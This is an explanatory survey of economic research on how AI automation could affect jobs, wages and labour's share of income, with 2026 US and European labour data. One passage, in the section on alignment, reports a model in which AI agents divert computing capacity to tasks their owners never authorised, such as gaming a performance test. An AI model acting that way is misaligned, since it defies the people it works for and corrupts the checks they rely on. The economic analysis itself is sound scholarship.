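With very many firms, competition wipes out the entire gain in profit, and workers lose about half their income. But the cooperative rate of automation is best only for owners. Workers still lose almost a quarter of their income at that rate, so a government that also cared about workers would want a lower one.

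### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed, so workers lose jobs but not hourly pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let wages fall as firms lay people off. Lower wages make automation less attractive, but firms still automate too much because each bears only part of the lost sales. Suppose the wage in the example has fallen by 40% by the time firms have automated 30% of jobs. Automating a job then saves only 0.30 of the original wage, so firms stop at 30% instead of 70%. Fewer workers lose their jobs, but those who keep them earn 40% less.

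The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spend 30% there, seven competing firms automate 63% of jobs instead of 65%. More spending by owners narrows the gap further but doesn't close it, because the last jobs a firm automates save it very little, leaving its owners little extra to spend.

A more serious weakness is that the model covers one sector and measures income in money. In the basic version, firms produce the same amount however many people they lay off, so lower spending only lowers prices. Customers elsewhere and workers who keep their jobs gain from the lower prices, but the calculation of losses leaves these gains out. Money that owners don't spend in the sector may also become someone else's income. Finviz, an investor website, quotes this objection from MacDonell, a critic of a similar forecast. MacDonell adds that the US Federal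 Reserve can cut interest rates if demand is weak.

General-equilibrium models, which track income and spending across the whole economy, give mixed results. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026) models households that can save, own shares and move between low-skilled and high-skilled work. In this model, automation lowers total consumption if it makes existing equipment obsolete, makes it harder for workers to gain skills, and sends most of its profits to a few owners or abroad. With larger productivity gains and broader ownership, it raises consumption. A rough comparison with US data puts the country near the boundary between the two cases. Bayraktar chose the pessimistic case as a stress test, not a forecast, but it shows that consumption can fall even when the model includes owners' saving and spending.

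Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, also assume that layoffs reduce other firms' sales, but they reach a different conclusion about firms' choices. In their model, a firm can keep a team of specialists, whose salaries are a fixed cost, or replace much of the team with AI and pay for each use. The team provides better service than the AI, which lets the firm keep more of each pound of sales.

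Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90p of each pound of sales after AI fees and pays £40 in salaries, while an automated firm keeps 60p and pays £10. With sales of £120, the firm with a team earns a profit of £68 and the automated firm £62. With sales of £80, they earn £32 and £38. Keeping a team is therefore more profitable when other firms keep theirs and local spending stays high, but automating is more profitable when other firms automate and spending drops. Every firm is better off when all keep their teams, but once all have automated, none can profitably rebuild its team alone.

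This version depends on money leaving a city or region because the AI supplier and some owners spend their income elsewhere, so it applies more to a local economy than to the world as a whole. Having owners live locally doesn't necessarily solve the problem, and under some conditions it makes the trap more likely, because AI fees still leave the region.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They acknowledge that displacement had not reached the necessary scale by March 2026.

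### Taxes, basic income and agreements between firms

In the layoff-trap model, only a tax on automation fully closes the gap. The right rate per automated job is ℓ(1 − 1/N), the loss a firm imposes on its competitors by automating that job. In the example, with very many firms, the tax is 35% of the wage, or half of what a firm saves by automating a job, and it reduces automation from 70% of jobs to 35%. The revenue would equal about half the income that workers still lose, so how the government spends it matters a lot to them.

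The other policies change the incentive to automate too little or not at all:

- Retraining helps if it raises the share of lost pay that workers recover. The gap disappears when they recover all of it, and if they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.
- Giving workers shares in their firms returns some profit to customers. In the example with seven firms, handing over all profits would reduce automation only from 65% to 61%.
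- A tax on profits takes the same proportion whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable choice stays the same.
- An agreement between firms would work if all of them kept to it, but each would gain by breaking it.
- A universal basic income raises living standards and spending, but it pays people the same whether or not they have lost a job, so automating another job is just as profitable as before.

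The Forward Future newsletter's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* accepts the trap but argues that the finding on basic income rests on a flawed assumption. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas limit their finding to an unconditional payment from general revenue. Payments only to people who have lost their jobs would work like successful retraining and narrow the gap.

More capable AI widens the gap. If AI also produces more than a worker does, each firm automates further in the hope of taking customers from the others. Because they all do this, none gains customers, and the tax would have to be higher to offset the extra incentive. Any such tax could also push firms to automate abroad.

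Banerjee and Wang's remedy could be temporary. Automated firms would pay into a fund that goes directly to firms with human teams, at no cost to the government. The payments could stop once enough firms had human teams again, because keeping those teams would then be profitable. Which remedy is right depends on whether automation is always profitable for a single firm or only when others automate too. Neither paper has data that could settle this.

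### Would better alignment speed up job losses?

Employers have good reason to keep people checking the work of an AI they don't trust. In the translation example, apart from any new tasks, translators are left only with checking the AI's drafts. If agencies came to trust the drafts completely, they could stop paying for that hour of checking too. Better alignment could speed up displacement by making it safer to delegate work to AI. In the layoff-trap example, if more trustworthy AI halved k, firms in a market with very many competitors would automate every job instead of 70% of them.

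At a given level of competence, better alignment removes one reason to check an AI's work, though checking would still be needed because an aligned AI can make mistakes.

The change could be sudden. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. It shows that a small improvement in the AI can move this worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. Suppose a report takes an hour to write, while checking an AI's version takes 20 minutes and catches every error. If the worker has to rewrite each faulty report, delegating saves time as soon as the AI gets more than a third of them right. An improvement that takes the AI just past that point would switch her from writing every report herself to delegating them all. Sudden adoption would give workers less time to adjust than the English bootmakers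 had.

But poor alignment may not protect jobs either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human checking as a bottleneck for safe deployment, since the cost of automating tasks is falling quickly while expert checking is becoming more expensive. It predicts that firms under pressure to cut costs will use AI without checking it properly. If so, workers could lose their jobs even to untrustworthy systems.

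Misaligned AI can also lower wages directly. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to a task the owner never authorised, such as gaming a performance test. Workers and AI complement each other in this model, so when agents do less useful work, an additional worker is worth less to the firm. Output, wages and owners' income all fall. Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. When firms pay for more verification, useful output and wages rise.

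Better alignment is good for workers in that case because the division of tasks between people and AI stays the same. Pinter also lets AI take over more tasks while computing capacity stays fixed, with these results:

| Tasks that still need people | Capacity that agents divert | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 11.4% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 8.6% | 103 | 95 |
| 55% | 6.6% | 105 | 89 |

As automation advances, the agents divert less capacity because useful work becomes more rewarding for them, yet wages fall by 11%. The parameters are only illustrative. If the agents in the last row stopped diverting capacity altogether, the wage would rise from 89 to about 92, still 8% below its starting level.

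## Could the fall in labour income last for decades?

Wages could stay low for decades if AI took over tasks faster than the stock of machines, buildings and computers grew, or if it eventually took over every task. Investment probably helped end the long wage stagnation in nineteenth-century Britain. It could do so again, but only while there is important work that machines can't do. In several recent models, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, though wages fall in fewer of them.

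### What investment does to wages

Suppose workers and owners of capital each receive half of an economy's income. Capital per worker then doubles, and technology stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to wages changes by a factor of

2^((σ − 1)/σ)

At an elasticity of 0.2, Allen's estimate for Britain, the exponent is −4. The ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 1 to 1/16, and capital's share of income falls from 50% to about 6%. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, the ratio rises to 1.41, and capital's share rises to about 59%.

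| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Return on each unit of capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +17% | +120% | −93% | 6% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | −29% | 50% |
| 2 | +46% | +21% | −15% | 59% |
| Infinite | +50% | no change | no change | 67% |

The wage doesn't fall in any row. This is true whenever capital and labour are the only inputs and doubling both doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling both inputs then leaves the wage unchanged. If the extra workers leave but the extra capital stays, fewer people share the same equipment, so an additional worker is worth at least as much as before the doubling.

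More capital can therefore reduce labour's share, but it can't reduce the wage by itself. A lasting fall in the wage needs another cause, such as machines continuing to take over tasks, people saving less so that capital per worker shrinks, or a shortage of a third input like land or energy. In the earlier example, the farm hands' wage halved because land was scarce.

### A race between automation and investment

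Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens when automation and investment both continue. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks. Machines can do some of them as well as people, and only people can do the rest. As automation spreads, the existing machines have to cover more tasks and people crowd into fewer. A worker earns more than a machine only while

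K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K/L is capital per worker, measured so that one unit can do one worker's job, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With four units of capital per worker, the limit is 80% of tasks. Beyond that, some people have to do the same work as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

The next table applies their equations with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks.

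| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker (4 units of capital) | Wage (4 units of capital) | Wage (8 units of capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation first raises wages, because machines make the output of automated tasks plentiful and the work that still needs people becomes more valuable. Later it lowers them. Extra capital delays the decline, but no amount of it helps once machines can do every task.

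It is unclear which side of the peak today's economies are on. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would still raise average wages, and finds that the highest possible wage depends only on capital per worker. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the starting values put the economy slightly past the peak, so more automation lowers wages unless investment keeps up.

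They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

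With the starting values used, the wage drops by almost two-thirds, from 1.40 to 0.50. In the two AGI scenarios, it stays at 0.50 while output goes on to grow by 18% a year.

The bout of automation is the closest to Britain's experience, because wages recover once capital has caught up. How long that takes depends on how fast capital grows. Suppose AI suddenly raises the share of tasks that machines can do from Korinek and Suh's starting value of 61% to 90%, and then automation stops. Capital per worker has to roughly double before the wage starts to rise, and grow about three and a half times before the wage returns to its original level.

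| Yearly growth in capital per worker | Wage starts to rise | Wage back to its old level |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, as in the AGI scenarios | after 4 years | after 8 years |
| 2% | after 34 years | after 64 years |
| 1.1%, as in Britain from 1830 to 1860 | after 61 years | after 116 years |

These estimates leave out other productivity gains, which would shorten the waits. But even a temporary collapse could outlast a working life if investment grew only at historical rates.

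If automation never stops but some tasks always remain, the effect on wages depends on its speed. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, capital can't accumulate fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages collapse permanently.

A scarce resource makes this much worse. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. After 25 years workers earn no more than machines. The fixed input limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation. However, their model doesn't allow for new technology that gets around the shortage, as it often has in the past.

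In a version of the model where people differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns ever more, while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine earns its owner. A society could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even when machines could do them. But slowing automation enough to keep wages growing would eventually mean giving up nearly all of the economy's potential output.

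### When computing power sets the wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about the average wage but just as pessimistic about labour's share. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance, can stay the same size while everything else grows. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because so many are available to do it that their wages are too low for automation to be worth the computing power.

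For workers who compete with AI, the wage approaches

wage = A × computing power needed to do the worker's job

where A is the value of what one more unit of computing power can produce. Suppose an hour of an accountant's work takes 20 units of computing power, and each unit could earn £2 elsewhere. As with the handloom weavers, the cost of using a machine limits pay, here to £40 an hour. At £30, firms would hire accountants to free up computing power, which would push the wage back up. People whose work is left to them because it isn't worth automating earn less than the cost of replacing them.

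A doesn't keep falling as computing power becomes plentiful. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, doubling computing power doubles what they produce. As in the last row of the elasticity table, wages level off, output keeps growing, and labour's share tends to zero. If all workers together could do the same amount of work as 100 units of computing power, their share could be at most 50% with 100 units in use, 10% with 900 and 1% with 9,900.

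Computers could take a long time to match the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo uses an estimate from 2023 that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second, and puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. By those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. The gap is smaller if AI can do a job with less computing power than a brain uses.

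To argue that workers as a group gain, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AI and producing things exactly as people did before. They would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy that already makes the best use of its resources, moving them can't raise total output, so they must be producing at least as much outside the zone. Total wages with AGI are therefore at least as high as before.

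Individual workers can still lose, and the path of total wages depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If firms have plenty of computing power and are waiting for better algorithms, automation comes in jumps. Total wages can then drop for a time, and when AI learns the last task that only a certain group could do, that group's pay falls at once.

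Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research, and his equations imply that wages in this case grow with technology instead of levelling off. For example, if computing power grows by 10% a year and the parameter for how fast new ideas get harder to find is 2, wages grow by 5% a year and output by 15%, so labour's share of income still tends to zero.

### Objections to Restrepo's result

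Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), the official discussants of Restrepo's paper, doubt that workers would gain. In *Discussion*, they point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job.

In Korinek and Suh's model, whether full automation lowers wages depends on the starting point. The wage after full automation is 0.50, exactly what workers would earn with no automation at all, so it satisfies Restrepo's condition. But it is almost two-thirds below the wage of 1.40 at the start of their simulation, when workers already benefit from machines that do other tasks. Moving to a zone without AI wouldn't restore that wage, because the zone would need to rent machines, and the rent roughly triples with their parameter values.

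Thompson and colleagues also object that computing power and labour may not be the only scarce inputs. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if land or energy limits output, since a zone without AI would have to compete for them. He replies that AI should help expand their supply, and that the total of wages and income from other scarce resources would still rise. But that total can rise while people who own no land earn less. On the farm in the earlier example, wages halved even though wages and rent together rose by a quarter.

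Their other objections make the timing and the size of the effect less certain:

- People might always prefer a human for some work. Few would pay to watch computers compete in place of athletes.
- The owners of AI companies could gain so much political power that workers no longer receive what their work is worth.
- Computing power may not keep growing quickly. Yearly improvement in processor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer.
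- Automation can be possible long before it is cheap. They cite an estimate for computer vision in which people remain the cheaper choice in many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

Slower growth in computing power would give workers more time, which makes a sudden fall in wages less likely.

### Better machines and poorer children

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes a loss that passes from one generation to the next. In its model, people are unskilled when young and skilled when old. They save half of what they earn in youth and invest it in machines and their own skills. Machines are perfect substitutes for young workers but make older workers more productive. Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as effective.

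| | Before | Generation young at the time | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young worker's wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Output while they are young | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Machines and skills in use | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.01 |
| Lifetime well-being | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

People who are already old gain enormously, because they own the machines and have the skills. Everyone born later is worse off. Their wages in youth are 60% lower, but their lifetime well-being falls by only about 20%, because they earn higher returns on their savings in old age. Each period in the model is half a lifetime, so the loss lasts far longer than a few decades.

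Sachs and Kotlikoff attribute the lasting damage to lower saving. Young people earn less, so they save less, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines and skills. This explains why output falls back from 51.9 to 22.7, but not why the wage is low. In another version of their model, the government takes over some of the machines and pays their income to the young. Savings recover, and the stock of machines and skills rises to almost four times what it would otherwise be, but the wage is still 2.03 because machines can replace young workers so easily. The young are better off in that version because they receive 5.15 in payments on top of their wages.

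Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little. In some versions of their model, small improvements do harm but large ones eventually help. Saving has a similar effect in the 2012 example, where people save half their wages. If they saved more than two-thirds, its formulas imply that later generations would gain from better machines, because more of their lifetime income would come from the higher returns.

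### Work that machines can't do

Labour can keep its value if even a few essential tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits output, however plentiful the others are. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42% over that period, because better machines made automated tasks cheaper and so held down the share of income spent on them.

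This evidence is encouraging for workers, but the task figures are rough. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call their numbers preliminary.

The same logic limits how much AI can add to output. Suppose AI could do all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of US income, for free and in unlimited amounts. With their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, output would rise by less than a fifth. The workers and capital in the remaining tasks would then receive all income and earn almost 80% more. But if the cognitive workers found no other work, total pay would still fall by about a tenth. In practice, many would look for jobs in the remaining tasks and push down pay there, as former weavers did when they took up stocking knitting.

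In the long run, the result depends on the last few tasks:

| Last tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can never do 3% of them | Falls to zero | Falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year |
| The share done by people shrinks for ever but never reaches zero | Stays near 36% | Keeps accelerating slowly |
| Machines can do all of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

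If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years. Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore be of little use in predicting how workers eventually fare. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, full automation would come around 2060.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as firms collect data, and it also allows opposite outcomes. In the model, capital's share of income collapses if the data end up improving only tasks that machines already do, but approaches 100% if machines keep moving into new tasks quickly enough.

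History gives some support to the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. But those computers still needed people to decide what to do with them. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up greatly only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers do mainly because the two groups disagree about these bottlenecks.

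### The debate over "Capital in the 22nd Century"

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think the bottlenecks will eventually disappear. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* reconsiders Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital adds little without more workers to use it, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which fits the low estimates of the elasticity of substitution described earlier.

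Robots that can work without people would remove this limit. Each new robot would be about as useful as the last, and the share of income going to the robots' owners would approach 100%. Wages wouldn't have to fall for this to happen. But people who start with nothing would find it much harder to catch up, since they usually do so by saving from their wages. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

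Land and minerals could slow this process, but Trammell and Patel note that natural resources receive only about 5% of world income. They expect resources to become a serious limit eventually, though perhaps not for a long time. Wages could suffer sooner, because in Korinek and Suh's model an input with a 10% share was enough to make wages peak within about a decade.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both that labour's share would go to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. The newsletter TheZvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that the argument tacitly assumes that governments would respect private property on any scale and redistribute little, and that people would stay in control of their investments in a world of much smarter machines. These are good objections to a forecast about who will own the distant future, but they have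 less force against the narrower claim that labour's share would fall if robots could do all work.

Capital that can reproduce itself without human labour might be an early sign of a lasting fall in labour income. Forethought's interview with Trammell, *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, discusses how to measure this.

### Lower wages or only a lower share?

The models differ mainly in what they assume people will still be needed for, and in what else is scarce.

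| Model | Assumption that decides the result | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Whether machines can do every task, and whether capital keeps up until then | Collapse if machines can do everything; otherwise can rise or recover | Tends to zero after full automation |
| Restrepo | Computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs | On average at least as high as with no AI | Tends to zero |
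| Sachs and Kotlikoff | Machines easily replace young workers but not skilled older ones | Lower for the young in every later generation | Falls from 68% to 49% |
| Jones and Tonetti | Whether machines can do the last few tasks | Rise with output if labour's share holds steady | Can rise, hold steady or fall to zero |
| Trammell and Patel | Robots can do all work, and governments redistribute little | No fall required | Tends to zero |

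The two models that predict a lasting fall in wages both leave out any general improvement in technology. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation rises in step with general productivity. It would need about 52 years to return to its starting level if productivity grew by 2% a year, and about 11 years if productivity grew by 10%. Korinek and Suh also simulate AI that automates research, which makes productivity grow ever faster, and wages rise with it. Whether wages take one decade or five to recover could therefore depend on how much AI speeds up technical progress, and on whether limited supplies of land, energy or minerals hold it back.

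## Do wages and jobs in 2026 show such a fall?

Wages and jobs have not shown such a fall so far. American workers received a record low share of output in 2026 and their real pay hardly grew, but most of the fall in their share came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The clearest change since then is that employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do. Researchers disagree about how much of this drop AI caused.

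### The signs of a new Engels' pause

In a new Engels' pause, output per worker would grow quickly while real wages stayed flat and profits took a rising share of income, across the whole economy and for decades. The table compares that pattern with American figures for the third quarter of 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The profit figure covers nonfinancial corporations, and the others cover all businesses outside farming.

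| | Latest figure | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.4% in a year | Partly: the average since 1947 is 2.2% |
| Real hourly pay | +0.7% in a year | Nearly |
| Labour share | 52.7% | Yes: the lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Profit per unit of output | +18.7% in a year | Yes |

Corporate profits also grew quickly in the wider economy, rising by 22.8% in the year to the second quarter while real output rose by 2.1% (Batten, 2026, *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*). Inflation can't account for a difference that large, so profits must have taken a larger share of income.

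Output per hour therefore grew 1.7 percentage points faster than real pay. At that rate, the gap would take about 11 years to grow as large as the one in Allen's figures for 1800 to 1830. But one year is a very short time, and the estimates are still changing. The Bureau raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%.

### Before and after 2022

Labour's share was falling long before generative AI. It stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to *Fed's Barr* (Reuters, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives an official figure of 63.9% for early 2000. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. If it was still in that range when ChatGPT appeared, 7 to 10 of the 11 percentage points lost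 since 2000 had already been lost by then.

The more recent fall happened mostly in a single quarter. The next table uses the figures the Bureau published during the year, some of which it may have revised since.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 53.8% | 53.7% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| Real hourly pay, change over a year | +1.3% | +1.4% | −0.1% | +0.7% |

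The second-quarter drop in labour's share looks more like the effect of a jump in prices than of a new technology. Labour's share falls when prices rise faster than labour cost per unit of output. That cost rose by only about 0.3% in the second quarter, so for labour's share to fall from 53.7% to 52.8%, businesses must have raised prices by about 2% in three months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% while real hourly pay fell at a rate of 3.3%, which implies that consumer prices also jumped, rising at an annual rate of about 6%.

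If pay was slow to catch up with prices, labour's share should recover some of this loss. The share fell by a similar amount after past recessions, but this time there was no recession. If it stays near 53% once inflation settles, the fall will need another explanation.

Productivity growth is weak evidence of an AI effect too. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, attributes some of the recent growth to recovery from a slump in output per hour caused by heavy hiring around 2022.

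AI could also raise the profit share without replacing anyone, if the companies that sell chips and computing power earn unusually high margins. The national figures can't separate those profits from savings on wages.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compares employment in the more and less exposed groups.

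| Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the more exposed jobs had 89 by June 2026 and the less exposed jobs had 110. The first figure is 19% lower than the second, which is the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

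Employers hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, but the young workers already in those jobs didn't lose them more often than before. The old trades in English bootmaking shrank in the same way.

The effect on employment seems to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people ask its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how often people in an occupation handed over the whole task. Where people mainly used AI for help, employment in this age group didn't fall significantly, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners and assisting experienced staff.

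Pay has hardly moved in the same data. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, for both young and old workers. But the data leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in the highly paid office jobs where exposure is greatest. Employers may also be slow to change salaries, so pay could still fall later. Handloom weavers' pay, by contrast, collapsed while their numbers were still growing.

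The gap is large for the people it affects but too small to explain much of the national decline in labour's share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The jobs missing from those groups therefore come to at most about 1.2% of total employment. If AI caused the whole gap, output stayed the same and young workers earned as much as everyone else, labour's share would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points in three and a half years.

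### Is AI the cause?

Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The US Federal Reserve started raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Others suspect that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, that remote work makes beginners harder to train, or that school closures left graduates less prepared.

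Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

| Differences taken into account | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
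| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall. Over-hiring by technology firms isn't enough to explain it either, because the result is similar without those firms or without computer occupations.

Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Controlling for it halves the gap, and after controlling for all three factors, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. But this is hard to interpret, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books and courses, so a high share of graduates may be one reason why an occupation is exposed. If so, controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without education as the ends of a range. They also find a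 gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, which poorer education among graduates can't explain.

The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, rising 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. It has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, which was complete by late 2022, could be the end of the boom. The other 17 points came later, when a return to normal should have been over.

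The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ADP customers in the sample tend to be larger firms, with a higher share of workers in exposed jobs than the country as a whole. The 19% figure is therefore probably too high for the average young American in an exposed occupation.

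A general hiring slowdown may account for some of the rest. American employers have been hiring fewer people and losing fewer, at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. That hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. In Canada, youth hiring has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). In the American payroll data, by contrast, employment of young workers in less exposed jobs grew by a tenth.

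AI probably caused part of the gap, because the link with automated tasks and the continued widening are hard to explain otherwise. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

### Evidence from firms that adopted AI

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) also looks for an effect, by comparing Danish workers who use AI with similar workers who don't. Its latest survey, from late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared how users' and non-users' earnings had changed since before ChatGPT's release.

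They found no difference in earnings, hours or hourly wages. The results were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who reported large gains in productivity. Firms that encouraged chatbot use hired and paid much as other firms did.

Work did change in other ways. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers did not promote its use, and 17% where employers did. These tasks included checking AI output and fitting AI into the firm's routines. Most users who saved time spent it on other work. Some users also moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But people often change occupation to get a raise, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth. Too few users made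 such moves to affect average earnings.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark. But firms that had adopted chatbots were no more likely to have cut back on them than firms that hadn't, which is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline.

However, AI can lower the going wage even at firms that have never used it, as with the insurance claims handlers described earlier, and comparisons of this kind can miss that effect. If pay rises by 5% both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, but would have risen by 8% without AI, the study finds no effect, even though everyone earns nearly 3% less than they would have. Firms that don't yet use AI might also hire fewer beginners because they expect to adopt it soon. We can therefore learn little from the Danish results about losses that spread through the whole labour market.

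### Other European evidence

Studies from elsewhere in Europe also find changes in hiring before changes in total employment. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. But the Banque de France's October 2026 study, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found no discernible fall in total headcount. An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring rather than by dismissing existing staff. A review from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, cites similar effects on young workers in Britain.

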